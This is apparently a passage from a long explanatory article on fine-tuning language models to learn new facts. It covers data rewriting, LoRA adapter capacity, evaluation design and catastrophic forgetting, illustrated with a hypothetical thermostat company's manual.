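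Models fail on questions that combine two learned facts for a partly different reason. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and two OpenAI models recalled the new facts perfectly. They did no better than chance when they had to combine two of these facts and answer immediately, but they did well when they could write out the steps. Writing out the first step puts its result in the prompt, where the model can use it for the second. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) traces the failure to fine-tuning that presents a fact as an answer to give rather than as something to reason from. When facts were written as something to reason from, the model combined them more often than facts it already knew.

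Another option is to train the model to write out such steps. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to recall relevant ones before answering. On some two-fact questions, it did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. It also improved on strict reversals, but stayed well behind that model. When asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, it went through the invented celebrities one by one and checked what it remembered about each. This works only if the right name comes up and the model recognises it.

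The learned habit of recalling facts also helped with a second set of facts that the team had not used in reinforcement learning. Adding rewritten text about the first set did not help with the second. This seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that rewording some people's biographies made it easier to get answers about the others. But their questions asked for the same six details about everyone, while Chaudhry and colleagues tested inferences about a differently structured set of facts. It is safer for the thermostat company to assume that every fact needs its own rewordings.

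### How much rewriting it takes

Even a couple of dozen varied examples per fact can make a large difference. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They compared repeating the statement in two fixed formats with using 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and answers, and consequences of the fact.

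Each answer was graded both strictly and leniently. For example, if a question asks whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, strict grading accepts only the right conclusion, that it would melt. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that states only the melting rule. After training on the repeated statement, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones, so the models could often state a fact without being able to use it. After training on varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points.

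Repeating the statement for longer did not consistently improve answers to questions that required using the fact. But training on 24 varied questions that asked only for the fact, with no worked applications, cut the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points. A company therefore doesn't need to foresee every way customers will use a fact. At 24 examples each, its 1,000 facts would need 24,000 question-and-answer pairs, which a larger model could write from the manual.

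This result is less encouraging than it looks, for two reasons. O'Neill and colleagues measured these gaps after training on a single fact, whereas the company would teach 1,000 together. Their sample questions also all name Zorvathine, so they test the fact in the direction it was trained. The result therefore doesn't contradict Berglund and colleagues' finding that paraphrases don't help with reversals.

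Teaching a model the contents of whole documents has taken far more text. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) started with 265 articles and short books, or 1.3 million tokens. Further training of Llama 3 8B on the original text made it slightly worse at multiple-choice questions about them. The team then had GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and ideas in each text and write about how pairs and triplets of them are related, a method they call EntiGraph. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the original amount. Training on it raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2% (guessing would give 25%). Adding more simple rephrasings of the texts improved accuracy so little that the team stopped at 38 million tokens.

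Rewriting adds no new information, so Yang and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of why it helps. They treat knowledge as links between entities and assume that a model learns only the links it trains on. If the text links A to B and B to C, the rewriting step can spell out the link from A to C. After t rounds of rewriting, the share of all possible links the model knows is roughly

p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t)

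Here p is the share of links in the original text, and C is the further share that rewriting can eventually add. Links of type k make up a fraction μ(k) of the links that rewriting can add, and each round of rewriting includes any given one with probability a_k. A link with a one-in-1,000 chance per round needs about 700 rounds to have an even chance of appearing. Links with a high probability therefore tend to appear early, and the rest take more and more text. This matches the results, in which each doubling of the number of tokens added about the same number of points to accuracy.

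Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, let the model choose how to study. It first proposes strategies suited to a document, such as a timeline for a historical period or a quiz on obscure details, and then writes training text by following each one. The team trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model with several methods, generating about 4 billion words for each kind of rewriting, and tested it without the documents:

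| Training text | Obscure Wikipedia facts | Facts from financial reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Generated question-answer pairs | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active reading, general | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active reading, aimed at the test | 66.3% | 61.5% |

Paraphrases stopped helping early, probably because there are only so many ways to reword a document. Question-answer pairs did well at first but also levelled off. Active reading was still improving at 4 billion words, which is more than a million words for each of the 3,449 Wikipedia questions. Even then, the best-trained model got only 27% on the full set of financial questions, many of which involve reasoning as well as recall.

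For a small project, it may take less work to vary the input than to write new text. Pulivarthi and colleagues swap some of the input tokens for random ones in each epoch but still train the model to predict the original next token, so it never sees the same input twice. On the storage manual, this raised Mistral's score from 29.7% with ordinary training to 43.5%. On documents about invented companies, a version that hides tokens instead of swapping them reached about 27%, compared with 13.6% for ordinary training and 6.8% for the untuned model. Training on nine or ten times as much rephrased text gave between 22% and 27%, depending on the comparison. Combining the two methods worked best. These experiments all trained on documents, so it is uncertain how much the method would add to training on question-answer pairs.

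The thermostat company's case lies between these extremes. If its manual has 50,000 tokens, rewriting it at Yang and colleagues' ratio would produce 17.5 million tokens. That is feasible, but nobody could check all the text by hand, and the fine-tuned model would be trained on any mistakes made by the model that wrote it. Starting with 24 examples per fact, the number O'Neill and colleagues used, seems more sensible.

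### Six questions about one fact

The company can find out what its own model has learned by asking about the same fact in several ways. Suppose the manual says that the red light blinks when the thermostat has lost contact with the boiler, and that a steady red light means the batteries are low. The training set has one pair for each of these facts. The first question below repeats a training question, and the other five are new:

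| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Trained: "What does a blinking red light mean?" | The thermostat has lost contact with the boiler |
| Paraphrase: "My thermostat keeps flashing red. What's wrong?" | The same |
| Reverse: "How does the thermostat show that it has lost contact with the boiler?" | The red light blinks |
| Two-step: "The red light is blinking. Will my heating come on tonight as scheduled?" | No, because the thermostat can't reach the boiler |
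| Near-miss: "What does it mean if the red light stays on?" | The batteries are low |
| No answer: "What does a blinking purple light mean?" | The manual doesn't mention a purple light |

Before fine-tuning, the company should ask the untuned model all six questions, once without help and once with the relevant lines of the manual in the prompt. The first run shows what the model can guess, and the second shows whether it can answer when given the relevant facts. In O'Neill and colleagues' tests, the untuned model scored 4% without the fact and 91% with it, which left plenty of room to see an effect of training. If the model can't work out that the heating will stay off even with those lines in the prompt, getting that question wrong after training doesn't show that it failed to learn the fact.

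After fine-tuning, the pattern of right and wrong answers matters more than the total:

| Result after fine-tuning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Cheerful greeting, wrong answer to the trained question | The model has learned the style but not the fact |
| Only the trained question right | It has memorised the answer to one form of words |
| Trained question, paraphrase and near-miss right, reverse wrong | It has the fact in one direction |
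| Only the two-step question wrong | It can state the fact both ways but can't build on it |
| "Lost contact" for the near-miss as well | It responds to "red light" and ignores the rest of the question |
| A confident meaning for the purple light | It answers whether or not it knows |
| The same answers as before training | Training has had no visible effect on this fact |

If the model can answer only the trained question, the company needs more varied examples, and probably more epochs. If the model fails the reversed question, the company needs pairs that start from the fault. If it fails the two-step question, the company should first let it write out its reasoning, which may be enough. If it confuses the two similar lights, it needs training examples that contrast them. If it makes up a meaning for the purple light, it needs examples of declining to answer.

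More than one of these can happen at once. A model may learn the fact well enough to use it in every direction and still invent a meaning for the purple light, so the last question needs a separate score. A model that declines every question would get the last one right and the other five wrong.

Grading should be strict and require a reason for the two-step answer, because a model that always says no would otherwise pass.

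One fact is also far too few to test. The model might guess what a blinking red light means because it is a common warning, or it might fail on this fact while learning most of the others. With 50 facts chosen at random, a score of 60% on the paraphrases would have a margin of error of about 14 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a model that has learned most of the manual from one that has learned hardly any of it, but not to choose between two training runs that differ by five points.

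## How much a LoRA adapter can store and where its limits lie

If the thermostat model fails on reworded questions, the company might suspect that the adapter is too small. A rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B trains one parameter for about every 1,300 in the model, which may seem too few to store much more than a greeting. A higher rank or full fine-tuning should fix the problem if size is the cause, but otherwise the company will pay for a bigger training run and get the same wrong answers.

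### Memorising random tokens

Tan and colleagues measured how much an adapter can hold by training it to memorise nonsense. Each training sequence has 64 tokens, drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Picking one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes log₂(2,048) = 11 bits, so a sequence contains exactly 704 bits. Knowing a language doesn't help to predict it, and neither does knowing the other sequences. A model that gives a sequence x the probability p(x) could encode it in −log₂ p(x) bits, so the information it has stored about x is

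stored bits = 704 + log₂ p(x), or zero if this is negative

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 scores 704, and one that has learned nothing about the sequences should score zero. Qwen2.5-0.5B starts below zero. Before training, it would need 1,068 bits to encode an average random sequence because its predictions are fitted to real text, and training has to undo this before the model can store anything measurable.

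To find the limit, the team trained the same adapter on more and more sequences until the total stopped rising. One rank-16 adapter stored 620,000 bits from a set containing 1.4 million, and the same amount from a set containing 2.9 million. Doubling the set again raised the total only to 653,000. The researchers then divided such totals by the number of trained parameters:

| Trained part of a small model | Parameters | Bits per parameter |
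|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

Per parameter, a rank-16 adapter's capacity is within 14% of full fine-tuning's. Because the model in this table is tiny, the team could train it for 256,000 updates. After 16,000 updates the figures were 14 to 34% lower, so results from a short run partly reflect how fast an adapter learns rather than how much it can hold.

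Placement mattered more on a real language model. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter on the MLP layers stored 2.27 bits per parameter, while one of nearly the same size on the attention layers stored 0.53. A likely reason is that an MLP adapter directly changes the model's internal state at the position where it predicts the next token, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier positions. Some of the gap may come from training settings, though. With the learning rate tripled, the attention adapter stored nothing, while the MLP adapter did as well as before.

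### A thousand facts need little of the room

Tan and colleagues tested a rank-1 adapter on every linear layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the thermostat company's model. The adapter stored 2.00 bits per parameter across 1.15 million parameters, or about 2.3 million bits in all. The amount stored was still rising when training stopped.

Suppose each of the company's 1,000 facts takes 50 bits to store. This is a generous estimate, since a random eight-digit part number takes 26.6 bits and identifying which of the 1,000 questions it answers takes another 10.

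1,000 facts × 50 bits = 50,000 bits, or about 2% of 2,300,000

The smallest adapter could hold 46,000 such facts. A rank-16 adapter, at the same 2 bits per parameter, could hold about 740,000. Even at the attention adapter's 0.53 bits per parameter, 1.15 million parameters could hold the company's facts 12 times over. So a lack of space can't explain why a model trained on 1,000 pairs gets the facts wrong.

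Tan and colleagues also attached a rank-16 adapter to a network with random weights. When training could also adjust the scale of the network's outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 on the pretrained version with the same adjustment. Since an adapter can evidently store this much in a network that understands nothing, its capacity in bits is little help in predicting whether the model will recall the right fact when a customer rewords a question.

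The adapters also went through their training data far more times than the thermostat model will. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, training ran for 160 epochs on the largest set of sequences, while the company plans ten.

### From stored bits to correct answers

A second experiment by the same team shows how much repetition matters. They trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for three epochs. Among 2,000 ordinary examples they hid 36 random eight-digit numbers, each as the answer to a question such as what a certain user's code is. The numbers contain about 950 bits in total.

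| Copies of each number in the data | Times seen in three epochs | Bits stored, of 26.4 | Rough chance of producing the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 12 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

The last column is calculated from the average number of bits still missing per number. An adapter with room for millions of bits had stored only a sixth of the bits in a number after seeing it three times. With one question-answer pair per fact, the thermostat model would see each fact ten times in ten epochs, which puts it between the top two rows. However, its facts are mostly simpler than these numbers, and a higher learning rate would store them faster.

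Training with reinforcement learning taught the model none of the numbers. Reinforcement learning rewards answers the model has already produced, and the model never guessed an eight-digit number correctly. A company therefore can't expect this method to teach a model part numbers.

In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found another gap between storage and recall. They trained adapters to reproduce texts and lists exactly, and fitted the fall in the training loss with a power law:

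fall in loss = C × r^α × ℓ^(−β) + b

Here r is the rank, ℓ is the number of answer tokens, and the other constants depend on the model and data. The formula fits closely, so raising the rank predictably lowers the loss. But models with a low loss often recalled almost nothing correctly. If a model always picks its most probable token, it is certain to pick the correct one when that token's probability is above 0.5. Below that, another token may be more probable, and a single wrong token can make the rest of the answer wrong.

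For example, suppose training on the battery answer brings ten of its eleven tokens to a probability of 0.99 but leaves "nine" at 0.3. The average loss is then about 0.12, low enough to suggest that training has worked. But if "six" has a probability of 0.4, every customer will still get the answer "six months". The company should therefore check the model's answers rather than rely on the loss curve.

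### Three thousand facts at rank 1

How does a very small adapter do with real facts? Pletenev and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 facts it didn't know, using rank 1 on the MLP layers, ten epochs and a learning rate of 0.001. They then asked all 21,036 of their questions, including the trained ones, with ten different prompts each, and ran two general benchmarks:

| New facts | Trained questions right | MMLU | TruthfulQA, one right answer | Questions refused |
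|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.7% | 38.2% | 3,189 |
| 1 | 100% | 68.2% | 35.9% | 758 |
| 10 | 100% | 61.5% | 30.5% | 0 |
| 50 | 100% | 66.0% | 30.6% | 0 |
| 100 | 98% | 66.3% | 30.4% | 1 |
| 500 | 100% | 64.9% | 29.0% | – |
| 3,000 | 98% | 57.9% | 29.4% | – |

The near-perfect recall on questions worded exactly as in training agrees with the arithmetic above and indicates that a rank-1 adapter is large enough to store a few thousand facts.

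The results in the other columns are less encouraging, because training on a single question and answer removed three quarters of the model's refusals, and training on ten pairs removed them all. One fact uses almost none of an adapter's capacity, so the model can't have lost its refusals because the adapter was full. This result fits the view that fine-tuning on answered questions quickly teaches a habit of answering.

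With ten new facts, the model also began to repeat itself. Before training, it gave 48,136 different answers across all the questions, and afterward it gave fewer than half as many. In the runs where this happened, the most overused answer was Alençon, a town in Normandy, which came up 9,393 times among some 210,000 answers. Before training, no correct answer had come up more than 661 times. The researchers attribute the repetition to small training sets made up mostly of unknown facts. With 50 facts, the number of different answers recovered to about 37,000, and with 100 it passed its original level. A company training on 1,000 varied pairs is probably at little risk, but one that tries out its software on ten pairs could see this repetition.

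The team classed every fact as known, partly known or unknown to the model, before and after training. After training on ten new facts, 2% of the questions had moved up a class and 24.5% had moved down. After 3,000, 22% had moved up and 23.5% had moved down, but most of the improvement came from the trained questions, which make up 14% of the test. Some of the moves down may not reflect lost knowledge. In one example, the model said before training that Amir Mokri was born in Iran and afterwards said Tehran, which counted as forgetting. Others were clear mistakes, such as placing the Swiss municipality of Gachnang in the canton of Aargau after correctly placing it in Thurgau before training.

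The adapter probably didn't overwrite older knowledge because it ran short of space. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article led by John Schulman, counts 3 million parameters in a rank-1 adapter on every layer of this model, about 2 million of them in the MLP layers. At 2 bits per parameter, those 2 million can store 4 million bits, and 3,000 facts at 50 bits each would take up less than 4% of that. Tan and colleagues didn't test a model this large, but their figure would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 25 for the adapter to be full. MMLU scores also fell further after training on 10 facts than on 500, which is hard to explain by a lack of space.

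Pletenev and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ten paraphrases of each question kept recall at 99% for 3,000 facts but cut the MMLU score to 44.1%. Adding ten facts the model already knew for each new one reduced the share of questions that moved down a class from 23.5% to 14.9%, but recall of the trained facts fell to 48%. The model may therefore have forgotten less mainly because it learned fewer of the new facts.

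These results seem to conflict with the advice to write two dozen versions of each pair. However, training on the larger sets also involved 11 times as many weight updates, at a high learning rate. The company could write the extra versions and run fewer epochs to keep the amount of training about the same.

### Phone books that fill an adapter too soon

In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) did find a limit on how much an adapter can store. They trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on invented phone books and false statements, such as one placing Paris in Italy, using ranks from 2 to 1,024 and between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens of data. At each rank, performance held up to a certain amount of data and then dropped sharply. That amount was larger at higher ranks.

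Their largest phone book is nevertheless very small compared with the capacities Tan and colleagues measured. If an entry takes about 25 tokens, the book's 20,000 tokens make 800 entries. Each ten-digit number contains 33 bits, so the whole book contains roughly 27,000 bits. A rank-2 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model has about 6 million parameters and can store some 12 million bits.

The difference probably comes from how often each entry was repeated in training. Every run had 1,500 updates of eight examples, however long the phone book, so each entry appeared 300 times when there were 40 entries and 15 times when there were 800. Back and colleagues' saturation point is therefore better read as the amount an adapter of that rank can learn in 1,500 updates.

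This would also explain a disagreement about efficiency. Back and colleagues found that low ranks, around 4, stored the most per parameter, but Tan and colleagues found that storage per parameter rose with rank. When training stops early, there is little time to fill the extra parameters of a large adapter.

The phone-book results of Xu and colleagues also support this for one of the two models. With ordinary training at rank 64, Llama-3.1-8B recalled 59.3% of the numbers. With a training method that concentrates on tokens whose probability is still below 0.5, the same adapter recalled all of them. Qwen3-8B gained much less from the method, and at rank 1 it recalled under a tenth of the numbers with either method. Rank evidently affects how much a model learns in a limited run, even when the adapter has plenty of unused capacity.

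Splitting the data among several adapters also seemed to help. On a 64,000-token phone book, eight rank-4 adapters did better than one rank-32 adapter of the same total size, provided the right adapter was always chosen. But the settings suggest that each small adapter got its own 1,500 updates, in which case the eight would have had eight times as much training in total. In a test with research papers, choosing the adapter whose text was most similar to the question gave worse results than using a single adapter for everything.

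### Raw text, questions or both

Those papers make up PaperQA, Back and colleagues' test of more realistic material. It uses the introductions of 15 machine-learning papers from 2024 and 2025, with 30 questions on each. A third of the questions ask for stated facts, a third for how ideas in the text relate, and a third for the logic of the argument. GPT-4.1 scores each answer from 0 to 10. The researchers trained a rank-16 adapter on different versions of the same material:

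| Training text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original introduction | 3.2 | 4.6 | 947 |
| 40 question-answer pairs | 5.9 | 5.4 | 1,401 |
| Original and pairs | 6.3 | 5.4 | 1,841 |
| 8 summaries and pairs | 6.4 | 5.7 | 2,995 |
| 4 rewrites and pairs | 6.7 | 5.4 | 3,004 |
| All of these | 6.8 | 5.6 | 4,088 |

Training on question-answer pairs worked better than training on the original text, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with Gemini. Part of the advantage may come from the test, which also consists of questions. Mixing in other formats raised Llama's score by almost another point and made little difference to Qwen's. All the runs had 1,000 updates, so the gain from mixing formats didn't come from longer training.

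The adapters had millions of parameters and made hundreds of passes through about a page of text, but even the best averaged under 7 on the judge's scale, where a score from 4 to 6 means partly correct, with a significant error or omission. When an adapter with that much spare capacity gives partly correct answers, a higher rank is unlikely to fix them.

The quality of the pairs mattered, since models trained on pairs written by GPT-4.1 did better than models trained on pairs written by Llama-3.1-8B. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, scores rose clearly up to 1.7 billion and from 8 to 14 billion, but hardly at all between 1.7 and 8 billion. If Qwen2.5 behaves similarly, the thermostat company would gain little by moving from its 1.5-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion one, at least for questions like these.

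### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Two well-known studies seem to disagree on whether full fine-tuning learns more than LoRA. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics. For each subject, it used instruction pairs (about 100,000 or more) in some runs and plain text (up to 20 billion tokens) in others, and it tuned the learning rate separately for each method. After training on the programming pairs, the fully fine-tuned model solved 49.7% of a set of programming problems, while the LoRA models solved 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256. After training on plain code, the LoRA model solved only 22.4% even at rank 256, compared with 26.3% for the fully fine-tuned model.

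Thinking Machines Lab, by contrast, found that LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning from each example and ended with the same loss. The lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction and reasoning data, with ranks from 1 to 512. Matching full fine-tuning required the adapter to cover all the layers, or at least the MLP layers, and to have more capacity than the data needed. A low-rank adapter learns as fast as full fine-tuning at first, then falls behind as it runs out of capacity.

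The size of the dataset explains most of the disagreement. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit of information per token, and Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model holds at least 80 million bits. Putting the two together gives rough figures for Biderman and colleagues' experiments and for the thermostat company, whose 1,000 answers have about 11 tokens each:

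| Training data | Information, in bits | Room at rank 16 | Room at rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat answers | 11,000 | 37 million | 590 million |
| Programming pairs | 73 million | 80 million | 1.3 billion |
| Plain code | 20 billion | 80 million | 1.3 billion |

The programming pairs would nearly fill a rank-16 adapter and fit easily at rank 256, where LoRA caught up. The plain code is far too much for either. In Biderman and colleagues' mathematics experiment, rank 64 scored 62.4%, close to the 64.2% from full fine-tuning, even though the dataset has more tokens. Many of its questions are rewordings of one another, so it presumably contains less information per token.

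One bit per token can be a large overestimate. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) continued the training of small models on 6 billion tokens of recent web pages and found that LoRA with a high enough rank matched full training on Gemma-3-1B. Most of those pages were new copies of pages at addresses that earlier crawls had already visited. Full training raised Gemma's score on questions about recent news by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, so LoRA had only a small gain to match.

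By this estimate, the thermostat project would have to be thousands of times larger before LoRA's capacity limited it. However, neither side of the debate tested recall of new facts. Biderman and colleagues tested skills, and Thinking Machines Lab mostly compared average losses, which can stay low even when a token is wrong. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests of recall, full fine-tuning barely helped either, so the company would probably see the same failures on reworded questions even if it trained all 1.54 billion weights.

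### Layers, rank and learning rate

The choice of layers affects how well an adapter learns. Thinking Machines Lab found that an adapter on the attention layers alone learned more slowly than a slightly smaller one on the MLP layers, and that adding attention layers to the MLP layers didn't help further. Biderman and colleagues found much the same for programming, as did Back and colleagues for phone numbers and false facts. Back and colleagues also report that training sometimes failed when they adapted only some of the layers at a low rank. Covering every layer is therefore safer, even if most of the benefit comes from the MLP layers.

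Many small projects still adapt only the attention layers, as Hu and colleagues did in 2021. In *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on 360 questions and worked solutions from an engineering course. At rank 16, the answers' overlap with the reference solutions rose by 0.08 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models followed the course's format of solution, method and teaching points more reliably. The researchers note that they didn't test whether the mathematics was right. Researchers using this design can easily conclude that fine-tuning worked when the model has learned only how the answers look.

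A rank-16 adapter on all layers has ample capacity for 1,000 facts. Biderman and colleagues recommend setting the scaling constant a to twice the rank, which they found crucial at rank 256, while Thinking Machines Lab used 32 at every rank and couldn't improve on it. At rank 16, both approaches give 32. Newer variants of LoRA seem to make little difference. Back and colleagues got no consistent gain from two of them, and *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that variants perform much like the original once each has a suitable learning rate.

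That learning rate needs to be about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, according to both Thinking Machines Lab and Biderman and colleagues. A badly chosen rate also hurts LoRA more. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on sorting prompts into safe and unsafe. At rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored 2 points higher. But LoRA's rate was four times too high, which lowered its score on the validation data by 3.4 points, while the same error lowered full fine-tuning's score by only 0.2 points. This sensitivity adds to the doubt about Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, which reports a single rate.

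Too high a learning rate can also damage what the model already knew. LoRA usually does less of this damage than full fine-tuning. After training on the programming pairs, Biderman and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of common sense and school science, while their rank-64 LoRA model averaged 50.9%. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the training data equally well, but can forget more at large learning rates. Pletenev and colleagues' rate of 0.001 is twice the highest that Biderman and colleagues recommend trying, so some of the damage they measured may come from that setting. The company could check this cheaply by training at several lower rates and comparing how well the resulting models recall both new and old facts.

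## Why facts the model already knew get lost

Models lose old facts in this kind of training, mostly while they are learning the new ones. A lower learning rate may limit the loss, but it doesn't explain it. The cause isn't obvious, because nothing in the thermostat company's 1,000 pairs contradicts what Qwen2.5-1.5B learned earlier about capital cities or AA batteries, and an adapter has far more capacity than the pairs need.

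### The damage comes late in training

Gekhman and colleagues devised SLiCK for *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, in which they fully fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on 6,142 short questions, such as where someone was born or who someone is married to. They kept the training set the same size but varied the share of Unknown facts in it from none to all. The test questions covered the same 12 kinds of fact about other people and places, so the model could answer them only from what it already knew.

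The model learned the answers to known questions quickly and the answers to unknown ones slowly. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known training examples and few of the unknown ones. By 50 epochs it had learned every training answer, and test accuracy had fallen:

| Training facts | Test questions | Accuracy at the peak | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
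| Half Unknown | All | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| All Unknown | All | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| All Unknown | HighlyKnown only | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The first two rows are low partly because a third of the test questions were Unknown from the start. The last row shows the damage more clearly. After fine-tuning, the model got 44% of the questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly with every prompt.

The researchers also deleted the Unknown examples from each mixed training set and trained on what was left. At the peak this made almost no difference, but after 50 epochs the models trained without Unknown examples did much better. Unknown examples therefore do little harm until the model learns them. A simple formula, fitted to results from all the runs, captures this:

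accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set that is known examples the model has learned, and U is the share that is unknown examples it has learned. When half the set is unknown examples, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points, which matches the fall from 43.0% to 38.8%.

Early stopping, which means ending training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks, avoids nearly all of this loss, but only because the model hasn't yet learned the new facts. That suits a company that wants a certain style of answer, but not one that wants the model to learn its manual. In Wu and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's models were still getting better at reworded questions at the thirtieth epoch, so the epochs that teach the most may also cause the most forgetting.

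Changing the Unknown answers to "I don't know" also stopped the decline. With half the set relabelled this way, the model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, no matter how long it trained. But it answered only 56% to 59% of all the questions, so it got about 35% of the total right, which is less than the overtrained model did.

### The same pattern in a small model

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the thermostat company's model, with 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. The model picked up the answer format in the first epoch or two, and its accuracy on known facts outside the training set then peaked at 93%. That accuracy fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off when it had learned nearly all of them. A model trained only on the HighlyKnown facts stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning on questions and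 answers evidently doesn't destroy old facts by itself.

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, ending 11 to 12 points below models trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model knew less firmly. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MaybeKnown facts, which it could recall with some prompts but not others, fell from about 64% to 43%. Most of what a small model knows about heating systems is probably MaybeKnown, so the company could lose more of it than a test on capital cities would suggest.

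### Training only some of the layers

If learning new facts causes the loss, preventing the model from learning them should prevent the loss. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by training some of the weights and freezing the rest. Each MLP layer in this model has three matrices. The "gate" and "up" matrices expand the internal state, and the "down" matrix shrinks it again.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
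|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| MLP, "down" only | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| MLP, "gate" and "up" only | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| MLP, all three | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All layers, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

The more new facts a model learned, the more old ones it lost, whichever weights the team trained. The attention-only model still reached 94.6% on the known questions in its training set, so it had learned to answer in the required format. This is unusually direct evidence that a model can learn the form of an answer without learning the facts. It may also help explain why Lu and colleagues' attention-only adapters learned the layout of engineering solutions so well.

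A company that wants only the cheerful greeting could therefore freeze the MLP layers, but this doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all the attention matrices still caused forgetting, and the team had to train only one type of attention matrix to avoid it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, put LoRA adapters on just two types of attention matrix in models of 2 to 31 billion parameters. After training, answers about 21% to 52% of the related facts they tested had changed from right to wrong, depending on the model.

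### Holding the model to its earlier predictions

The thermostat company wants its model to learn new facts and keep the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues came close to this with self-distillation, which trains a model partly to imitate an earlier copy of itself. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy as the "teacher". They then trained on the full set with an extra term in the loss:

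loss = usual loss + λ × KL(teacher's probabilities, model's probabilities)

The KL divergence covers the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position in the training text, and λ sets its weight. The usual loss measures only how probable the right answer is. The extra term discourages the model from changing the other probabilities more than it needs to when it learns that answer. It requires no more data, only a second copy of the model running alongside the first.

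The team compared this with methods that restrict the weights instead of the output:

| Method, at its best setting | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay (shrinking all weights) | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty for moving away from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| The same, stronger for weights that matter to known facts | 94.8% | 82.6% |
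| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation cut the loss on known facts from 15 points to about 2, but lowered the score on new facts by roughly one point. LoRA reduced the loss by only about 5 points compared with full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues also found less forgetting with LoRA.

The new model learned slowly and did worst on old facts when its teacher was the original model, which hadn't yet learned the format. A later teacher had already begun to forget. To follow this recipe, the thermostat company would need some questions for the first epoch that Qwen2.5-1.5B already answers correctly, with the answers rewritten in the company's style.

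Both remedies also reduced forgetting when the model was trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below with attention-only training. However, the test had only 229 questions, and ordinary fine-tuning ended just 2.6 points, or about six questions, below its starting accuracy. The model therefore forgot much less than in the experiment with 8,000 new facts.

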